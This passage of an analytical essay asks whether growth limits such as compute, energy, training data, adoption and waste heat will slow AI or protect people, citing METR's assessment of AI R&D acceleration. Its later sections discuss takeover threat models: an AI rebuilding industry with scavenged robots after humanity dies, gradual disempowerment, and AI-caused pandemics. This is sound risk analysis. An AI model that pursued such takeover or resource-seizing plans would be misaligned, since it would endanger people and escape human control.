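| *Caulerpa* in California | Yes, from Monaco | Yes, after 17 days | Mainly the area that had to act | Yes, at that size |

An early warning helps because it leaves more time to respond. Suppose a process doubles every D years, people notice the danger when its size is W, and the harm threshold is H. If it keeps doubling, the time left is

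D × log₂(H/W)

A warning at an eighth of the harmful size leaves three doublings before the harm. That is 21 years for something that doubles every seven years, as CFC production did, but only nine days for something that doubles every three days. Within that time, people have to agree on a response and the response has to take effect. A long delay therefore doesn't always make the response too late. The CFC negotiations took years and still did a great deal of good, because the warning came early and the bans on spray cans had slowed the growth.

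The reindeer on St. Matthew Island had no such warning, because they went hungry only once most of the lichen was gone. In the spring of 2020, covid-19 infections in many European cities were doubling about every three days, while people who died of it typically died about three weeks after catching it. Infections could double seven times in that period, so by the time a city recorded its first death, it might have had more than a hundred times as many infections as when that person caught the virus. Governments that waited for deaths to rise were responding to the epidemic as it had been about three weeks earlier.

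Even ample warning is of little use if the people who could slow the growth have no reason to. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences published a good estimate of how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, early enough for a gradual response, but emissions have roughly doubled since. Most of the benefit of burning fuel goes to whoever burns it, while much of the harm falls on people in other countries or people not yet born, who can't vote in the countries that emit the most.

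Bearing the harm as a group isn't enough either if any member that holds back alone does worse than the others, as happened with the soil bacteria that died in their own acid. Parents don't have this problem, because a couple that has fewer children keeps most of the savings. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country couldn't gain much by carrying on alone. The toxins of *B. thailandensis* similarly limit what cells can gain by ignoring the signal.

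A late response does less lasting harm when the damage is reversible. The ozone hole opened before governments agreed to act, but the ozone is returning because the atmosphere slowly removes the chlorine. On Guam, the ecologist Julie Savidge showed in the 1980s that the brown tree snake was destroying the island's birds, but by then most of the forest species had disappeared or nearly disappeared. Zoos saved two species by breeding some of the last survivors, but the Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, was already extinct.

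## Reasons to expect AI growth to slow by itself

The 1960 forecast of an infinite population is a well-known warning against extending a curve too far. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses it against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Its defenders often have in mind AI a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as the average person. Thorstad argues that growth rarely accelerates for as long as that would take, and that nobody has given good reasons to think AI would get past all the usual obstacles. He doesn't say that such AI is physically impossible.

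### Good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years from 1971 to 2014, but this took about 18 times as much research effort at the end of that period as at the start. He argues that using AI researchers wouldn't remove the problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

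The chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Over those 43 years, research effort doubled about four times and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If chips had done the research themselves, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, progress would have accelerated despite the diminishing returns.

Thorstad also argues that more computing power doesn't bring an equal increase in intelligence. In chess, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Chips did not do the research that improved them, but AI might, so whether AI research speeds up or slows down depends on how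 quickly ideas get harder to find and on how much extra research each improvement in AI can do.

### When AI does the research

Economists often describe research with this equation:

A′/A = R^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of AI technology, A′ is the rate at which it changes, and R is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The larger β is, the faster ideas become harder to find. If R is constant, growth slows as A rises.

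Now suppose AI does the research, and an AI twice as advanced does twice as much of it. R is then proportional to A, and apart from a constant the equation becomes

A′/A = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, the ratio is 1.2, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 7 percent. If λ is instead 0.4, the ratio is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 7 percent.

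| Increase in A | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100-fold | 8.1 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 13.9 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 41.5 | 19.9 | 11.2 |

*Years needed for each increase, if the first doubling takes one year and β is 0.5.*

With the ratio at 1.2, A becomes infinite just before the fifteenth year, so something outside the equation would have to stop the growth. The difference between the columns is easy to miss at first, because a tenfold increase takes about six months longer when growth is slowing than when it is speeding up.

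A has no natural unit. One way to measure it is by how little computing power a given result takes. A hundredfold increase then means that the same work takes a hundredth of the computing power, not that the AI is a hundred times as clever.

Estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave a 60 percent chance that at least three years of progress would happen in one year once AI had fully automated AI research.

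### Tasks that AI can't do yet

A few slow steps can hold up a whole process. In Thorstad's example, engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm's components but not the rest, so the algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. AI research has slow steps too. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and AI can't help with that half, even instant coding will at most double their output of useful code, according to a discussion of a post by Kwa.

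In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) builds such bottlenecks into the growth equation. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it does with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips therefore needs both to improve fast enough, which means that each one's version of the ratio λ/β has to be above 1.

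In this model, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, so that nothing can replace anything else, automating 90 percent of the tasks allows at most a tenfold increase, because all the researchers crowd into the remaining tenth. That is Thorstad's figure. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the maximum is about 370-fold. In both cases the ceiling rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks, so it slows research for good only if some tasks stay out of reach.

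Tadepalli estimates the capability ratio at 3.45, with a 95 percent range from 0.60 to 8.22. His main evidence is that the length of software and research tasks that the best AI systems can complete with a 50 percent success rate has been doubling every four to seven months. He estimates the efficiency ratio at 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations.

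That result is less informative than it sounds. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from one number, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth do. The model also counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, not the chips they would need for experiments and training new models. The need for those chips could prevent an explosion even when both ratios are above 1.

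*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is not yet raising the productivity of AI research enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. By their calculation, each one-point rise in the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive, but the gain has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, judging by how much AI engineers say the tools help them. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that the effect has been getting stronger. They also note that acceleration could start and then stop, since none of these quantities has to stay constant.

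### Computing power for experiments

Researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training a model with it, which takes chips. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is a severe constraint because many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test them at close to full size. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. Davidson has replied that better researchers could waste fewer experiments, learn more from small ones, and look for improvements that need little testing.

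The question is partly empirical, but the evidence is still inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with labour. In its main model the two are good substitutes, so more AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour can hardly replace computing power, so adding many AI researchers would achieve little. The paper treats both results as tentative, partly because it had to construct its own measures of computing power and wages.

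If the second model is right, AI research can't run far ahead of the supply of chips.

### Chips, power and buildings

Thorstad thinks hardware is already close to some of its limits. The smallest parts of the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more transistors together produces more heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But total computing power has kept growing despite slower progress on individual chips, because companies have bought many more of them. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had been doubling about every seven months.

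In August 2024 Epoch AI published a study that concluded that the computation used in the largest training runs, which was growing about fourfold a year, could probably keep growing at that rate until 2030. The largest run would then take about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times as many as it took to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch expected electric power to be the tightest constraint, followed by chip production.

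So far this forecast has held up reasonably well. Fourfold growth each year for three years after GPT-4 leads to a little over 10^27 operations by early 2026. AI companies rarely publish these figures now, but an outside guess for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in 2026, is about 10^27. Reaching the 2030 figure from there would take another 200-fold increase, or nearly four more years at the same pace.

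Physical constraints on AI growth are already visible. By late 2025, makers of large gas turbines had already sold most of what they could build over the next several years, and memory chips had become much more expensive as data centres bought them up. Epoch AI found that a data centre using a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, takes 1 to 3.5 years to build. Companies can't quickly fix a shortage of chips or power, so these delays would matter most if software progress suddenly sped up.

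Money is another limit. In 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates of AI spending that come to about $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 percent of world output. Seven more doublings would exceed all of world output, so spending on chips has to grow more slowly at some point in the next several years, even without a financial crash, unless AI makes the rest of the economy grow much faster too.

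Slower growth in hardware would not stop progress in software, though it might slow it. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of getting an AI system to reach a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. That cost has halved six times as often as the price of computing, so cheaper hardware can account for only about one halving in six. Most of the others must come from better software, smaller models or thinner profit margins. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that advances in software have so far depended on steady growth in computing power, and nobody has seen how fast software would improve without it.

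### Running out of text

AI companies train language models largely on text that people have written, and the supply of that text is limited. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. (A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.) If training datasets kept growing at their recent pace, they expected companies to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

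The obvious substitute is text written by AI, but training on it can make models worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new set of text, trained the next model on that text alone, and repeated this for nine generations. Rare words and unusual facts disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline *model collapse*.

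If the web fills up with AI-generated text, AI growth spoils its own supply of training data, much as the soil bacteria spoiled their own surroundings with acid. Graphite, a marketing company, estimated in 2025 that about half of new articles on the web were mostly written by AI.

But in the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues discarded the human text after the first generation, which AI companies have no reason to do. When the team kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse if each generation trained on all the earlier text as well as the new text.

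A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n numbers, then produces n new numbers scattered around its estimate with variance s². If the next generation uses only the new numbers, every round adds an independent error with variance s²/n, so the total variance after k rounds is ks²/n, which grows without limit. If all the earlier numbers are kept, the batch in round k makes up 1/k of the pool, so its error moves the average by 1/k as much and adds only s²/(nk²) to the variance. Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the total variance stays below about 1.64s²/n. After 100 rounds, the typical error is ten times as large as in the first round if the old numbers are discarded, but less than 1.3 times as large if they are kept.

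Real models learn far more than a single average, and training data full of errors can still harm them. Yet the leading systems have shown no sign of model collapse. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, some of which earlier Qwen models had written. That is only about an eighth of the estimated stock of human text, although the stock includes a lot of writing hardly worth learning from.

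The larger change since 2024 is that AI companies rely much more on practice. A model attempts a mathematical problem or a piece of code many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Human text matters less here because code that passes its tests works no matter who wrote it. Practice therefore gets around the data shortage in work where a computer can check the answers. It helps less with work such as choosing a good research question, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and people may disagree about it. Progress on that kind of work could slow while it continues in mathematics and programming.

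### Slow adoption

"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a different reason to expect slow change. Even if AI becomes very capable, they argue, new methods have to be turned into useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which has taken decades in the past. Factories got little out of electric motors at first, because owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The large gains came after about 40 years, when factories had been rebuilt around many small motors and workers had learned new routines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, because users and regulators will want evidence that it is safe.

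They also think slow adoption holds back AI itself. Some knowledge comes only from using a system in the real world, and companies can't collect it much faster than people allow.

By simple measures, people have so far taken up AI much faster than factories took up electricity. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about 8-fold in early 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that asking a chatbot a question every day is far from reorganising a hospital, since neither figure shows how deeply AI has changed anyone's work.

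Critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a more serious objection in 2025. AI companies can use their own systems the day they finish training them, without having to persuade customers and often without needing a regulator's approval. If the feedback loop runs through AI research, slow adoption elsewhere has little effect on it. Slow adoption may reduce the revenue that pays for new data centres, but revenue is currently growing fast. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect the wider economy to change gradually, but a much weaker reason to expect AI research to slow down.

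### The pace in late 2026

The best evidence about the loop inside an AI company comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

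METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent range from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

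METR found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it might soon be able to.

A doubling of overall progress implies a larger effect on the researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each used to supply half of it, and compute still grows at its old rate, software has to supply three times as much as before for the total to double. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to supply two and a half times as much. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

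Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. If both matter equally and growth in computing power for experiments has not sped up, the rate of software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Months of faster progress also use up the easiest ideas, so even more labour is needed. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff at the company informally estimate about twelve times, but people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

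If METR is right about the cause, this counts against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, in which labour can't replace computing power at all. Under that version, ten times as much labour would have added almost nothing. This doesn't rule out a bottleneck that starts to limit progress later. METR's confidence also applies only to training compute, so a faster supply of chips for experiments could explain part of the change.

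METR found no obvious bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. The public evidence is also about tasks with clear answers, where training by practice works best, and METR says it can't be sure how far the result applies to messier work.

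Even so, forecasters who knew the field well had expected less. Mowshowitz cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. METR, in a separate review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026), judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. None of the public numbers shows growth at Anthropic slowing by itself. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down on purpose, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

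Faster progress still doesn't show whether the ratio λ/β is above 1. When AI first becomes useful to researchers, progress jumps because research effort increases. If the ratio is below 1, the jump fades. A year of data, much of it hidden, isn't enough to tell a jump that will fade from the start of a lasting acceleration.

### Limits that exist and limits that are near

Thorstad is very probably right that AI can't improve at an accelerating rate forever. But we can't tell from the existence of a limit how much growth will happen first. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". In his chip example, the number of transistors rose about three-million-fold while research productivity was falling.

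The price of AI follows the same pattern over a much shorter period. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even with this slowdown, the cost drops about 350-fold over the two years, assuming the rate slows evenly between those two points.

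The growth equation allows much more than that, even with parameters that make growth slow. In the example with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, suppose AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, as Cotra thinks may have happened at Anthropic. The growth rate rises to 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times its old value. If research effort then keeps pace with A, growth slows with every doubling of A, as the sceptics expect. But it returns to its old rate only after A has grown 10,000-fold, when A^(−0.1) has fallen to 10^(−0.4).

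## Whether limits on AI growth would protect people

Some people who think AI could be dangerous expect it to hit a limit first. Energy might run short, a very powerful system might wear itself out, or AI might be unable to harm people without wrecking the industry that keeps it running. Any of these limits would protect people only if it came before the harm.

### Running short of energy

Michael Harvey's book *The Age of Humachines* describes technology leaders' plans to merge people with machines. Rollo writes in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that Harvey hopes for an "ironic salvation", in which resource shortages cripple the project before it succeeds. One of Rollo's readers had also expected scarce energy to save people from AI, but she later decided that AI was moving too fast and that technology companies would get the energy first.

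She is probably right about who would get the energy. A shortage raises the price, and whoever earns the most from each unit can keep paying the longest. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 14 cents an hour, and if the price triples, 42 cents, which the owner can still easily afford. A household's bill also triples, but its income stays the same. An energy shortage could therefore hurt bystanders long before it stopped the data centres.

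Money can't quickly fix the shortages of gas turbines and chips, so these shortages slow AI companies down. But the shortages keep people safe only if dangerous AI would need much more hardware than companies already have, and nobody knows whether it would. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that the human brain is already close to the limit of energy-efficient computing, which would make it hard for AI to get far ahead of people on a small power supply. A commenter replied that a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory". A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at the same efficiency a one-gigawatt power station could run the equivalent of 50 million brains.

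A limit on efficiency does little to limit total computing if someone can build another power station. But quantity alone doesn't determine capability. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that a million squirrels can't beat a human at chess, although they have far more brain between them.

### An AI that wears itself out

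Another argument holds that an AI with extreme goals would ruin its own machinery before it became dangerous, rather as the soil bacteria died in their own acid. One version, which its author posted online, uses an equation for the complexity of the AI's internal state. Reduced to a single number Z, it looks like this:

next Z = αZ² + C − βZ

Here α measures how efficiently the system turns resources into useful structure, β measures how fast that structure decays, and C is input from outside. The author argues that β overtakes α as the AI approaches the sophistication its goals require, and that the system then breaks down.

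The equation doesn't support this. If C is zero and α and β stay constant, Z grows faster and faster once αZ is larger than 1 + β. According to the argument, Z should decay when α is 0.5 and β is 1. A Z of 3 does shrink to 1.5, but a Z of 5 grows to 7.5 and then to about 20.6. A large system breaks down only if β rises steeply with Z, and that breakdown protects people only if it happens before Z reaches the level at which the AI becomes dangerous. The author assumes both, and concedes that measuring α and β in real AI systems is an unsolved problem.

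### An AI that needs human industry

A better argument starts from the fact that AI needs people to supply its electricity, chips and spare parts. In an online debate about whether AI could take over, one participant argued that an AI that disrupted civilisation enough to disempower people would also destroy the trade and industry it needed. Power grids would fail within days or weeks, and data centres would fail with them.

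The other participant asked what would happen if everyone on Earth died suddenly and left behind one brilliant AI on a chip, with a solar panel and two robots. Solar panels can last 30 years. The robots could collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, build more robots from scavenged parts, and take as long as they needed to restart chip production. The first participant agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

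Whoever is right about the rebuilding, this limit takes effect only after people have lost control. If an AI releases a pandemic and then loses power because nobody is left to run the grid, the power cut comes too late to save the people the pandemic killed. The collapse of the grid would also kill many people, because they need it for clean water, food and hospitals.

Dependence on people could protect them earlier if the AI can foresee the consequences of losing them, because it would then have a reason to keep its suppliers alive. But it would also have a reason to make itself less dependent, and companies are already automating people's work for their own reasons. The first participant thought a successful takeover would probably be gradual, with people automating themselves out of the economy first. The need for human industry is therefore a good reason to doubt a takeover within days,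 and it may give people years to notice a slower one. It doesn't protect against someone who uses AI to make a weapon and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. No invention can get around this, so it is the most dependable limit on industry on Earth.

People use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with about 240 from the sunlight that the planet absorbs. Naudé (2026) estimates in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* that the heat from this power use currently causes around a thirtieth as much warming as carbon dioxide emissions.

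If people used a hundred times as much power as they do now, the waste heat would be about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a similar effect, and climate scientists expect a doubling to warm the planet by about 3°C in the long run.

At 2.3 percent growth a year, which Naudé gives as the historical rate, power use takes about 200 years to rise a hundredfold. Growth has been slower since 1998, at about 1.8 percent a year, based on Freitas's estimate of 12 terawatts for that year in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999). But if power use doubled every year, it would rise a hundredfold in less than seven years.

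| Power use, compared with today | Heat (watts per square metre) | Years at 2.3 percent growth | Years at one doubling a year | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.4 | 101 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 100 times | 4 | 203 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 times | 39 | 304 | 10.0 | 11 |
| 10,000 times | 390 | 405 | 13.3 | 79 |

*The last column leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which could more than double the smaller figures.*

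The warming figures come from the rule that a body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth's surface averages 288 degrees above absolute zero and the planet absorbs about 121,500 terawatts of sunlight, so adding P terawatts brings the temperature to

288 × (1 + P/121,500)^(1/4)

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) applies similar reasoning to any Earth-like planet and finds that energy use growing by 1 percent a year would make the planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years.

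### Robots that build robots

The idea of yearly doubling comes from a proposed *industrial explosion*, in which robots build factories that build more robots. Forecasters have estimated its speed by starting from today's factories. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using buildings and machines worth about $5.4 trillion. If all that output had gone into more factories and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years. The forecasters think skilled AI management could shorten this to roughly a year.

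This is speculative. The latest doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, and robots cannot yet run mines, power stations and chip factories without people. The seven years in the table also start when the robots' industry already uses as much power as the whole world does today. Starting at a thousandth of that size would add about ten years. But the forecasters expect each doubling to be faster than the last as robots become cheaper to make.

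They also estimate the Earth's carrying capacity for robots. They calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each. That would be about 12,000 robots for every person, using 500 times as much power as people use now.

### Why heat would stop people first

A limit that high would do little to protect people, because machines can work in conditions that people can't survive. Naudé cites a human survival limit of 35°C for the wet-bulb temperature, a measure that combines heat and humidity. Above that, the body can no longer cool itself, and a person dies after about six hours. Many chips run at 80°C or more. Hotter surroundings make cooling harder and computing less efficient, but only gradually. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, rises in proportion to absolute temperature, so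 11 degrees of warming would raise it by 4 percent.

Naudé calculates that if a superintelligence raised economic growth to 35 percent a year, waste heat would boil the oceans in about 26 years. But he assumes that energy use would grow nine tenths as fast as the economy, which gives 30 years. At that rate, power use would reach a hundred times today's level after about 15 years. By then the climate would already be harming people on a large scale, 15 years before the oceans boiled.

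More efficient machines would delay this. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) describes waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation, which is true only while efficiency stays the same. Today's computers use at least a million times the Landauer minimum energy, so they could become much more efficient. But even a millionfold improvement would offset only 20 doublings of computation, and it wouldn't reduce the energy robots need to smelt steel or move earth.

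Solar power on the ground also adds much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, although dark panels on pale desert sand are an exception. But supplying 2,000 terawatts, a hundred times today's power use, would take about 50 million square kilometres of panels at 20 percent efficiency in average sunlight. That is a third of the world's land, or about as much as all its farms and pastures. People would then run short of food, which the robots would not need, instead of overheating.

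Industry could also escape the heat limit by moving into space. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that self-replicating machines could take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. A complete swarm would leave the Earth in the dark, and most of the sunlight would disappear in the last few years of construction. Leaving a gap wide enough for the Earth's sunlight would reduce the swarm's energy by less than 1 percent, but whoever controlled the machines would have to choose to leave one.

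Soares makes the same point more generally. People can live only in a narrow range of conditions, and an AI could pursue most goals more easily by remaking the world. "Most transformations of the world aren't survivable," he said on the podcast The Great Simplification. On another podcast, Clearer Thinking, he said people would die as a side effect of AI using the world's resources. His argument depends on AI becoming powerful enough to remake the world and not caring about people, both of which are disputed. If AI did remake the world in this way, the limits on its own growth would give people little protection.

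In the near future, the carbon dioxide from AI's power supply will matter much more than its waste heat. The Nation (2025) reports that the electricity American data centres use is about 48 percent more carbon-intensive than the national average. Three gas plants that will power a Meta data centre in Louisiana have a planned life of 30 years.

### Heat as a warning

Heat may be more useful as a warning than as a limit. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) considers a scenario often called "gray goo", in which microscopic robots eat living matter and turn it into copies of themselves. If one robot and its descendants could each make a copy every 100 seconds with nothing in their way, they would consume all life on Earth in about two hours.

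Heat would slow this down a lot. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of robots releases about 100 megajoules, roughly as much as burning two kilograms of petrol. To keep global warming to about 4°C, the robots would have to spread their work over about 20 months.

Once the robots were producing as much heat as they could tolerate, they could add only a fixed amount of mass each day, so each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before. In one of Freitas's examples, the robots reach that point when they make up only 0.001 percent of the mass of living things, and the remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. The heat slows their growth from exponential to linear, but they still consume everything.

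Freitas was hopeful because people could detect the heat and use the extra months to destroy the robots. Peter McCluskey replied that robots wouldn't need to convert all the living matter at once. They could first cut it into pieces small enough to kill it, which takes much less energy, and convert it later. People would then be dead before there was much heat to detect.

Nobody has built anything like these robots, and Freitas thought they were very unlikely to arise by accident.

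### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, is a real example of digital growth limiting itself. Also called Sapphire, it began to spread early on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable computers on the internet, at least 75,000 in all.

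After about three minutes, the copies slowed their own growth by sending so much traffic that they interfered with one another. Some networks shut down under the load.

But the congestion also caused most of the harm. The worm disrupted services by overloading networks and taking database servers out of action. It did not delete files or steal anything. Most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines stopped working, Continental Airlines delayed some flights, and emergency dispatchers near Seattle had to work on paper. Moore and colleagues also list interference with elections.

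The congestion delayed the worm by at most about seven minutes. A worm that started on one machine and doubled every 8.5 seconds would have reached 90 percent of 75,000 computers in a little under three minutes if its only limit had been the shrinking number of computers left to infect. The actual worm took no more than ten minutes. Many network operators began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion, but almost every vulnerable computer was already infected. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concluded that the worm had spread too fast for people to respond effectively.

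Slammer was a simple program with no ability to plan or adapt, so it is weak evidence about advanced AI. The damage was also temporary and avoidable. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, and computers with the fix installed were safe however fast the worm spread.

### Ways in which AI is different

The strongest reason to doubt that AI will follow the pattern of a biological invasion is that AI companies have owners and managers who can decide to stop, which the worm, the reindeer and the cyanobacteria did not. The companies can cancel a training run or switch off a data centre, and a court can order them to.

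People can also see AI coming. They have been arguing about superintelligence for decades before anyone has built it, whereas ecologists often discover an invasive species only after it has spread. Large AI projects are hard to hide. Soares pointed out that the data centres are visible from space and use as much electricity as a city, so governments could check whether companies were obeying a limit. Unlike deer, people can debate a limit, and some politicians are already trying to set one. Rollo, a city council member in Bloomington, Indiana, said the city was the first to adopt a resolution for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every kind of mental work). However, a city can't enforce such a moratorium on companies elsewhere.

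The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to avoid harm, but it works less well for the largest harms. For example, a company worth $1 trillion might gain $20 billion by releasing a system six months early. Suppose the early release adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion, a little less than a year's economic output. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, five times the gain. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. Even if the courts worked perfectly, it would make money on average by taking the risk. Preventing this requires rules that apply before the release, or mandatory insurance.

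Companies also depend on customers. A company that ruined its customers would lose its income, so in this case harm to bystanders would slow growth. That protection is weaker if the company has other buyers. An AI company that lost its human customers might survive on sales to other automated companies, just as Guam's snakes could fall back on lizards.

### Harm that doesn't depend on size

The harm AI does often doesn't depend on how much it grows, although the comparison with weeds and deer assumes that it does. Soares mentioned cases of chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves, and each of those conversations used very little computing power. One copy of a capable model might be enough to help someone make a dangerous virus. A limit on the total size of the industry would not prevent such harms.

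Harmful tasks also take less computing over time. At the rate implied by Roodman and Bye's figures, a dangerous task that costs $1 million when AI can first do it would cost about $3,000 two years later. An AI industry that has stopped growing could therefore still become able to do harmful tasks that once required more computing than it had.

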